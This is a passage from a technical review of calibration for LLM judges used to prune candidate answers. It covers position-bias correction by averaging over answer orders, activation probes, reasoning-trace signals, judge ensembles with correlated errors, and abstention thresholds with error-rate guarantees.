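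None of these training methods has a published test on pairwise verdicts. Xiao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Wang, Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions. Li, Wu and colleagues came closest to judging when they used ConfTuner to estimate confidence in GPT-4o's answers, which resembles pointwise scoring. To train a judge this way, a developer would need comparisons with known winners and have to check AUROC as well as ECE. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on unfamiliar tasks, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the confidence became more accurate on average but less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

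## What does averaging over answer orders correct?

Permutation averaging removes position bias but leaves errors that don't depend on answer order. The pipeline shows the judge the same candidates in several orders and averages the results, which takes extra calls but no labels. Temperature scaling can't remove position bias, because it divides the bias and the judge's real preference by the same number. A verdict that changes when the answers swap places still changes after scaling.

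### Two answers in both orders

For a pairwise judge, the usual correction asks for each comparison twice. The probability that A wins is the mean of its values with A shown first and with A shown second:

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{first}}(A) + p_{\text{second}}(A)\right)$$

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the two values as a preference plus or minus a bias, measured in logits. Suppose a judge prefers A by 1 logit and has a bias of 2 logits towards whichever answer comes first.

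| | Logit for A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95.3% |
| A shown second | 1 − 2 = −1 | 26.9% |
| Average of the probabilities | | 61.1% |
| Average of the logits | 1 | 73.1% |

The judge picks whichever answer comes first. Averaging its logits over both orders cancels this bias and recovers its preference of 1 logit. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a result closer to 50%, and Cai and colleagues prove that under their model this happens whenever the judge has both a position bias and a preference.

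The two methods always choose the same winner, because each favours A exactly when $p_{\text{first}}(A)$ exceeds $1 - p_{\text{second}}(A)$. The choice between them therefore does not affect a knockout, but it does affect a pipeline that prunes above a confidence threshold.

Averaging probabilities also reduces overconfidence on the pairs where the judge is least reliable. In the example, the judge favours A with 95.3% confidence in one order and B with 73.1% in the other, an average confidence of 84.2%. One of those verdicts must be wrong, so on pairs like this the judge is right exactly half the time and overconfident by 34 points. Averaging the two probabilities for A, 95.3% and 26.9%, lowers the confidence to 61.1%. When both orders favour the same answer, averaging doesn't reduce overconfidence, since verdicts at 99% and 97% average to 98%.

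Averaging logits can give higher confidence than averaging probabilities. If A gets 99% in one order and 80% in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 89.5%, while averaging the logits gives 95.2%. The logit method is also sensitive to differences near 0 and 1, which are often noise in a judge that reasons before its verdict. If A gets 99.9% in one order and 1% in the other, the logit method gives 76%, while the average probability is 50.5%. The average probability is safer for deciding which options to discard, though neither figure is a measured chance of being right.

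Averaging the logits recovers the true preference only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Suppose the judge truly prefers A by 1 logit, but A gains 2 logits from coming first and B gains only 1. The logits for A are then 3 and 0, and their average of 1.5 overstates the preference. Two readings aren't enough to detect this error, because any two logits fit some combination of a preference and an equal bias in both orders. Differences in bias between pairs don't cause this error, because the pipeline measures each pair in both orders.

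### Average first, then decide

A pipeline can also take a verdict from each order and call the pair a tie if the verdicts conflict, but this loses information. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench using Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, which wrote a brief explanation before choosing A, B or a tie. Combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, with half credit for ties, while averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%.

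All of that gain came from pairs where the verdict changed with the answer order. If each of those pairs had counted as a tie, the averaged probabilities must have favored the right answer on at least 66% of them. GPT-4o's verdicts changed less often, and it gained only 0.3 points.

Averaging over answer orders produces less finely graded confidence when the judge reasons first. In a test with no tie option, swapping the answers changed GPT-4o's probabilities by an average of about 0.09, with or without a brief explanation. But the average squared change was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. When the average change and the average squared change are nearly equal, almost every change is close to 0 or 1. So after an explanation, GPT-4o gave nearly the same probability in both orders on most pairs and completely reversed its judgment on about 9%. The averaged confidence of such a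 judge is nearly always close to 50% or 100%.

### Longer lists

A judge can also rank many candidates in one prompt. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank lists of six or seven responses, and it tended to favour earlier ones. Asking for the ranking directly was more accurate than asking for pairwise comparisons first, but it produced the strongest position bias.

With more than two candidates, there are several ways to vary the order:

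| Method | Calls for n candidates | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible order | n! | 24 | 40,320 |
| Rotations | n | 4 | 8 |
| Rotations and their reverses | 2n | 8 | 16 |
| Random orders | any number, such as 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every pair, in both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 56 |

Rotation moves the front candidate to the back each time, so ABCDE becomes BCDEA and then CDEAB. Each candidate appears once in every position, but A still comes before B in four of the five orders. Adding the reverse of each order makes each candidate come before each of the others exactly half the time. Random orders achieve this balance only on average, but they let the designer choose how many calls to make.

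### Do balanced orders beat random ones?

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this on the list of score descriptions in a rubric. Their judges scored one text at a time by choosing among descriptions of each score from 1 to 5. This works as a multiple-choice question, so the order of the descriptions can affect the score.

The study compared three ways of using ten calls: five rotations and their reverses (balanced orders), ten random orders, and one fixed order repeated ten times. The table shows how often six open-weight judges chose the first and last descriptions when scoring news summaries with balanced orders. An unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time. The last two columns show how much balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings over the fixed order.

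| Judge | First chosen | Last chosen | Gain, summaries | Gain, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.083 | +0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | +0.050 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.011 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | +0.035 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.027 | +0.070 |

Balanced orders did about as well as random ones. Their correlations never differed by more than 0.015, and in 10 of 12 comparisons the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Both beat the fixed order for some judges, but the gains were only loosely related to how biased a judge was. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging improves agreement with people only when a judge is strongly biased. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B fit that conclusion, as they had the strongest bias on the summaries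 and were the only judges with statistically clear gains on both datasets. However, GPT-OSS-120B made a small but clear gain on the summaries despite having almost no bias, and Gemma 3 12B gained nothing on the stories despite a strong bias there.

Averaging over a few answer orders is enough, since three orders captured 70% of the gain from ten, and five captured 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times captured only 8%, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same answer each time. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, but adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced the bias by about a third.

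Averaging can change which candidate wins even when it barely changes the overall correlation. With four candidate texts per prompt, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. The range for GPT-OSS-120B was 21% to 38%. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties, since an average over ten orders can separate candidates that had the same whole-number score.

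When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. A pipeline that shuffles only the score descriptions would not correct for this effect.

### Essay scoring before and after correction

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, compared essays in pairs, presented each pair in both orders, and treated conflicting verdicts as ties. They then trained a small network to turn 5,000 comparisons into essay scores. The table shows how often reversing the order changed the verdict, and how well the final scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and this version penalises large errors more than small ones. ASAP is a collection of school essays, and TOEFL11 contains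 essays by people learning English.

| Judge | ASAP: verdicts changed | ASAP: agreement before → after | TOEFL11: verdicts changed | TOEFL11: agreement before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
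| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

Averaging over both orders helped the least consistent judges most, but the gains were small even for Mistral-7B, which changed about half its verdicts on TOEFL11 when the order was swapped. This is probably because Shibata and Miyamura sampled the pairs at random. Each essay came first about as often as second, so much of the bias would cancel over thousands of comparisons even without averaging. A pipeline that discards an answer after one comparison doesn't have this cancellation, so it may gain more from averaging than these results suggest.

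### Estimating the bias once

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and a designer might prefer to use the extra calls on new pairs. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed estimating a judge's position bias once and correcting every later comparison for it. If the pipeline picks and orders pairs at random, the answer shown first should win half the time. If the judge instead gives the first answer an average probability of 65%, the extra 15 percentage points come from position bias. One version of the method subtracts this excess. Another shifts the logits by the log-odds of the average, here $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$.

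The log-odds version can remove too little of the bias. Suppose the bias adds 2 logits to the first answer, and the judge would otherwise prefer the first answer by 3 logits in half of the pairs and the second by 3 logits in the rest. The logits for the first answer are then 5 and −1, so its average probability is 63%. The log-odds of that average are 0.54, about a quarter of the true bias. Averaging the logits would give exactly 2, but that requires token probabilities that are reliable near 0 and 1.

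Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the bias and the candidates' scores together, using only the verdicts. This often works even if the judge never sees the same pair in both orders. Say the judge compares three candidates, and the fitted logits for the one shown first are 3 for A over B, 2.5 for B over C and 3.5 for A over C. Without bias, the first two would add up to the third. They add up to 5.5, which is 2 too many. That sum includes the bias twice and the third logit includes it once, so the bias is 2 logits, and the corrected preferences are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. This takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to show every pair in both orders, although the pipeline has to repeat each comparison, or pool many prompts, to estimate its logit from verdicts.

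No single correction fits every judge. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, mostly open-weight models but also Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 nano. Order bias varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. In a test with five of the most order-sensitive judges, only 5% of the comparisons also appeared in the reverse order. Rankings calculated without accounting for order became much worse, but those calculated with an estimate of each judge's bias stayed accurate.

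These methods assume that a judge's bias is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues review earlier work which found that the bias varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. They simulated judges whose average bias was mostly between 0.3 and 1.2 logits, then let the bias vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of up to 1 logit. The rank correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still higher than when answer order was ignored.

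That is reassuring for ranking chatbots over many prompts, as Cai and colleagues do, because variation between pairs partly averages out. A single pruning decision doesn't benefit from this averaging. If the bias on one pair is 1 logit stronger than the judge's average bias, the corrected preference for that pair is wrong by 1 logit. Using both orders is therefore safer for the few comparisons that decide whether to discard an option.

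### Errors that don't depend on order

The 1-logit preference in the first example may not reflect quality. Suppose B is better by 0.5 logits, but A's greater length adds 1.5 logits in its favour. The judge then gives A 95.3% when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second, as before, and averaging the logits gives 73.1% for the worse answer. A preference for length or style applies wherever the answer appears, so averaging over every order doesn't remove it. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes in the judge's reasoning, such as accepting a false step in a proof in either order. Repeated scoring doesn't correct these errors either.

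For this reason, Cai and colleagues treat agreement with people as a separate problem. Even after they corrected for order, the shared ranking from their 21 judges did not match human preferences on non-English prompts. A ranking fitted only to the judges' verdicts on those prompts matched much better, so answer order did not cause the mismatch.

### Should a pipeline keep both answers when the orders disagree?

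When the two orders give conflicting verdicts, keeping both answers is usually right if a mistaken discard would be serious. Even if the averaged probability picks the better answer 70% of the time, it picks the wrong one the other 30%. If exactly one answer in the pair is correct, discarding the loser is worthwhile only when losing the correct answer is less than about three times as bad as keeping an extra one. A pipeline that must choose one answer, such as a knockout, should use the averaged probability rather than choose at random.

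Agreement between the orders is much weaker evidence that discarding is safe. Let $a$ be the accuracy of single verdicts and $d$ the share of pairs on which the orders disagree. Each of those pairs has one right verdict and one wrong one, so if the judge never calls a tie, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

$$\frac{a - d/2}{1 - d}$$

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Pairs on which the orders disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
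|---|---|
| 5% | 81.6% |
| 20% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 100% |

Judging each pair in both orders is most useful when order causes most of the judge's mistakes. Swapping the answers can't expose mistakes the judge makes in both orders, so a judge that rarely changes its verdict isn't necessarily more trustworthy. In Wang and colleagues' results on RewardBench, GPT-4o was 88.4% accurate and reversed itself on about 9% of pairs, which implies that its verdicts were right roughly 92% of the time when the orders agreed. An 8% error rate is acceptable if losing the right answer is ten times as bad as keeping an extra one, but not if it is a hundred times as bad.

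A disagreement between the two orders is also weaker evidence of a near tie when the judge has a larger position bias. In Cai and colleagues' model, the orders disagree whenever the judge's underlying preference is smaller than its bias. With a bias of 0.2 logits, they disagree only when the preference is below 55%, so a disagreement indicates a near tie. With a bias of 2 logits, they can disagree at preferences of up to 88%. A pipeline that kept both answers after every disagreement would then rarely prune. It would do better to apply a threshold to the averaged probability, and to fit that threshold on labelled pairs that the judge has seen in both orders.

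## Do hidden states, reasoning traces or other judges predict errors better?

Judging a pair in both orders can't expose a mistake that the judge makes both times. Such a mistake might be detectable from the judge's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally), the steps of its written reasoning, or the verdicts of other judges. In some tests, each of these has predicted errors better than the judge's own confidence did. The gains often shrink when the task changes, and none of the studies below used its signal to discard options during a search.

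### A linear probe on the judge's activations

Research on question answering gives some reason to examine a model's activations. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that stated confidence and token probabilities both omit some of the information in those activations. Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activations towards low confidence and 7.0% when they shifted them towards high confidence.

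Radharapu and colleagues turn a judge's activations into a confidence score with a linear probe. The judge reasons and gives its verdict as usual, under a prompt that asks it to mention any doubts. The pipeline then takes the vector of activations $h$ at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model, and computes

$$\hat{p} = w \cdot h + b$$

with the result clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, and minimises the Brier score of $\hat{p}$ over verdicts known to be right or wrong.

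The training set had 4,000 labelled verdicts, half from PPE Correctness, where one answer is right, and half from PPE Preference, where people chose the better answer. The table averages ECE over eight judges, the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models from the earlier comparison of stated confidence.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.055 |
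| PPE Preference | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| JudgeBench | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.089 |
| RewardBench | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.132 |

On JudgeBench, which the training data did not include, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every judge, though only slightly lower for GPT-OSS-20B. But on RewardBench it did worse than stated confidence for every judge. The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as agreement.

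The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it used 4,000 labels and the other signals used none. Platt scaling with the same labels might have corrected much of the error in stated confidence, but Radharapu and colleagues didn't test that. The probe was also hardly better than stated confidence at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. Over the seven judges with published figures, its AUROC on JudgeBench averaged 0.62, against 0.60 for stated confidence.

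### Is a cautious probe better for pruning?

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the poor RewardBench result to the probe's low confidence in verdicts that were mostly right. They also found that the verdicts with the highest probe confidence were fewer but more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence.

Caution is useful when a wrong discard does great harm. Suppose losing a needed option is 100 times as bad as keeping a useless one ($V = 100c$), and every wrong verdict discards a needed option. Acting on a verdict that is right 99.5% of the time saves $c$ and loses $0.5c$ on average, so a probe too cautious to act on it misses a net gain of $0.5c$. Acting on a verdict that is right only 95% of the time saves $c$ and loses $5c$ on average, a net loss of $4c$, which is eight times as large as the missed gain.

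At $V = 5c$, discarding is worthwhile whenever the verdict is more than 80% likely to be right. J1-Llama-8B was right on 84% of RewardBench pairs, so acting on all its verdicts would have been worthwhile overall. If all of the probe's error on those pairs was underconfidence, its average confidence was 65%, and a threshold of 80% would have prevented most of the savings.

The probe isn't cautious on every benchmark, either. On JudgeBench, J1-Llama-8B was right 55% of the time, and the probe's average confidence could have been as high as 68%. This probe seems to have learned roughly how often the judge was right in training, about 60%, and adjusted too little for harder or easier tasks. The probe for Llama 70B adjusted more, averaging about 82% on RewardBench and at most 72% on JudgeBench. A developer who relies on a probe being cautious should test it on comparisons as hard as those in the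 search.

### When activations know more than the verdict

A probe can also replace the judge's verdict by predicting the better answer directly. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this on 50 open-weight judges. The most striking result was on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders, while a probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

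Much of that gain came from answer length. A rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. So the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

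On JudgeBench, though, the probe scored 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the raw verdict was larger where length alone predicted the right answer well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when a length-only classifier is right at least about 75% of the time, and on JudgeBench it is right 52% of the time. Search candidates usually come from one model answering one prompt, as JudgeBench pairs do, so the small gain on JudgeBench is probably a better guide to pruning than the large gain on LLMBar.

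The evidence conflicts for judges that score one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gain from using activations on two sets of rubric scores. But in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), probes on a few dozen internal features predicted experts' ratings of summaries better than two judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases.

### Finding hard problems is easier than ranking candidates

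Code offers a stricter test of whether a probe still works on new tasks. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B judge their own programs, answering yes or no without reasoning first. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each verdict was right, then tested them on a different programming language or benchmark. LiveCodeBench contains competition puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROC.

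| Test | Qwen: token probability | Qwen: probe | GPT-OSS: token probability | GPT-OSS: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| New language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |

When tested on a new language, the probe lost most of its advantage for Qwen and about half of it for GPT-OSS. On a new benchmark, both probes were close to chance. Campos and colleagues also tried reading only six directions in the activations. They found these directions by copying parts of one program's activations into another's and checking whether the verdict changed. Reading only these directions raised the AUROC on new languages to 0.728 for Qwen but gave no advantage for GPT-OSS.

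Even the better figures overstate the probe's usefulness for pruning. Ordinary AUROC mixes programs from different problems, so a probe can score well by recognising problems on which the judge is unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, the AUROC in a new language was about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.65 for GPT-OSS. A search chooses among candidates for the same problem, where the probe's signal is weakest. The probe might be more useful for deciding when to turn pruning off.

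Probes can also be used to predict position bias. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained them to predict from one order of the answers whether the verdict would change if the answers were swapped. Across four small Qwen and Llama judges, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on JudgeBench and, without retraining, from 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The probes beat a predictor that combined stated confidence, logits, answer lengths and the judge's first choice.

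A pipeline could use this to judge a pair in both orders only when the verdict is likely to flip, although Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how many calls that would save. Even on the JudgeBench pairs where the verdict stayed the same in both orders, these judges were right only 60–69% of the time.

### Inconsistencies in the written reasoning

VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, needs no hidden states. It applies to judges that check claims against a source and write out each step, and it looks for signs of error in that text. Suppose a judge checks a summary with four claims against a news article. It finds three claims supported and one unsupported, but its verdict is "supported". It also quotes two passages, one of 12 words that appears in the article and one of 8 words that doesn't. VERDI's three signals are then:

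- agreement between steps and verdict: three of the four steps fit the verdict, so 0.75
- balance of sub-claims: three of the four claims point the same way, so 0.75
- quotations that match the source: 12 of the 20 quoted words, so 0.60

One unsupported claim is enough to fail the summary, so the correct answer was "not supported". If the judge had given that answer, only one step in four would have fit the verdict, and agreement would have fallen to 0.25. Defined this way, the signal can be low even when a rejection is sound.

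A logistic regression, trained on labelled verdicts, combines the three signals with four simple counts: words, hedges such as "partially", negations and quotations. Its AUROC on the three public benchmarks was:

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.681 | 0.699 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.654 | 0.648 | – |
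| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

This is a clear improvement on token probabilities, which were at or below chance on these benchmarks. VERDI also beat token probabilities on factual questions in the job site's own checks with GPT-4.1-mini. Its AUROC was 0.83 against 0.72 on claims about a résumé, and 0.92 against 0.71 on details of a job posting. It failed on overpromising, with an AUROC of 0.46 against 0.74 for stated confidence. Overpromising is a judgement of style, which gives the judge few separate claims to check or passages to quote.

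Qi and colleagues also used the score to send doubtful verdicts to people. On three of the company's checks with GPT-5.4-mini, flagging 17–23% of verdicts caught 71–88% of the errors. The remaining verdicts were 95–97% accurate. That would be accurate enough for pruning at $V = 10c$, but not at $V = 100c$, where the error rate has to be below 1%. They used the threshold that best separated errors from correct verdicts, so a threshold fixed in advance could do worse.

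The regression also transfers poorly. Trained on the company's data, it had an AUROC of 0.52 on SummEval and 0.63 on FEVER. Training on FEVER worked better, with 0.76 on the company's data and 0.62 on SummEval. Part of the problem is the four counts, which reached 0.84 on their own on the company's data, slightly above the full model. The three trace signals reached 0.72. Long or hedged reasoning may be a sign of errors on one task but only of thoroughness on another.

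Some mistakes leave no inconsistency for VERDI to detect. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict, often because the judge had misread the evidence at the start. VERDI also doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons, which many pruning systems use.

### One model that weighs several judges

Another model may detect a mistake that the first judge's reasoning hides. In Tian and colleagues' fuser ensemble, several judges compare two answers, and each gives a verdict, a stated confidence and an explanation. Another model, the fuser, reads these along with the question and both answers, then gives its own verdict and confidence.

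Qwen3-235B was the best fuser on JudgeBench, with 86.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064. When it judged alone, its accuracy was 77.4% and its ECE was 0.118. A majority vote of the judges had 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.108, and a vote weighted by confidence and entropy had 81.7% and 0.085. The fuser overruled the majority on 46 of the 350 pairs and was right on 34 of those 46, so the judges' explanations gave it useful information beyond their votes.

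The result depends heavily on which model does the fusing. Only four of the twelve fusers beat the simple majority vote, and seven did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 76.9% on its own to 68.6% as a fuser, and its ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.214. GPT-4o stayed at 49.7% accuracy, but its ECE rose. It overruled the majority on 118 pairs and was wrong on 112 of them.

A single good judge may do nearly as well as several combined. Tian and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-R1 ten times and took the majority verdict, which was 85.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.072. The best fuser got only three more pairs right.

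### Mistakes that judges share

Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests, because judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes with the same information is roughly

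$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the cases. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

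A pipeline that discarded an option only on a unanimous vote would therefore be wrong about once in 11 discards. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But Kohli found about two effective votes on RewardBench's pairwise comparisons too. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three language datasets, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

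Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. However, stronger judges may be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer.

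Even a different kind of judge may not help detect errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with JEV, the commercial judge that returns probabilities but no text. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but where the human labels are right, a language model used as a second judge would usually agree with JEV's mistake.

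### What each signal needs

| Signal | Access | Labels | Extra model calls | Tested in a pruning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The judge's hidden states | 4,000 verdicts in the main test | None | Not on a judge's verdicts |
| Trace signals | Step-by-step reasoning about claims and a source | A few hundred verdicts or more | None | No |
| Fuser | Verdicts, confidences and explanations | None, except to choose a good fuser | One for each added judge, plus the fuser | No |
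| Panel vote | Verdicts only | None, except to measure shared errors | One for each added judge | Yes, in knockouts |

A probe needs access to the judge's hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models such as Claude and Gemini, and developers may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes. The closest test of hidden states in a search is Kirin's small classifier, which read the activations of the model generating the branches, not those of a judge.

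## Can a judge's error rate be guaranteed by letting it abstain?

A developer with labelled examples can set a threshold on any of these signals for when the judge should abstain, so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. This works for any judge, because one with uninformative confidence will abstain on nearly everything. But the guarantee only limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, and a search can still lose its only good branch to one wrong verdict.

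### Trading coverage for accuracy

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. The error rate on those cases alone is the selective risk:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{answers accepted}}$$

A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their classifier got 93.5% of the images right when it never abstained. They chose thresholds using about 5,000 labelled images, aiming for 99.9% certainty that each error limit would hold.

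| Error limit | Coverage on new images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The method uses only the order of the confidences, so the coverage it leaves depends on discrimination and not on calibration.

Coverage limits the savings in a pruning pipeline, because a judge that abstains on 80% of comparisons can discard an option in at most the other 20%.

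### Lowering the threshold until the test fails

Jung and colleagues adapted the idea to judge models in 2024. The developer picks a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, then runs the judge on a calibration set of comparisons with human labels. Starting from a high threshold, the procedure counts the $n$ verdicts at or above it and the $k$ errors among them. It then computes the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few errors:

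$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent verdicts with error rate $R$. If $R^{+}$ is at most $\alpha$, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests again. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. In this invented example, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%:

| Threshold | Verdicts | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound |
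|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% |

The pipeline would use a threshold of 0.85 rather than 0.80. The observed error at 0.80 is still well under 10%, but a judge with a true error rate of 10% would do this well by chance about 14% of the time.

Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

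If the judge makes no errors, the bound passes once $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, so the number of verdicts needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Certifying with 90% assurance that the error rate is at most 10% takes at least 22 error-free verdicts, and certifying at most 1% takes 230. A single error raises these numbers to 38 and 388. For the 10% target, the first threshold must therefore be low enough for at least 22 verdicts to reach it.

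These figures count accepted verdicts rather than labelled comparisons. If only a tenth of the judge's verdicts are confident enough to accept, certifying a 1% error rate takes about 2,300 labelled comparisons. A pipeline needs roughly that error rate at $V = 100c$ if every wrong verdict discards a needed option.

### Simulated Annotators and cheaper judges first

Jung and colleagues paired this test with a new confidence signal, Simulated Annotators. The judge sees five comparisons with one person's choices, then predicts which answer that person would prefer in a new pair. The method repeats this with examples from five people and averages the judge's probabilities. On chatbot answers, it raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.64 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.72 and cut its calibration error by more than half.

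It is unclear how much of this comes from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues attached random choices to the examples, AUROC on the chatbot answers still reached 0.71. On summaries, random choices barely improved AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.734, while real choices raised it to 0.755.

Their full system is a cascade in which Mistral-7B judges each pair first, then passes it to GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo whenever the previous judge isn't confident enough. Each judge has its own threshold, fitted only on the comparisons that earlier judges left undecided. The test for each threshold uses $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of the three is unsafe is still at most $\delta$. If all three are safe, the overall error rate is also within the limit, because it is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates. Splitting $\delta$ this way raises the number of verdicts needed per judge,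 even if none are wrong, from 22 to 33 for a 10% error limit and from 230 to 339 for a 1% limit.

The test on summaries aimed for 90% agreement with people. It used 500 calibration labels in each of 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting its own 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold with 90% observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
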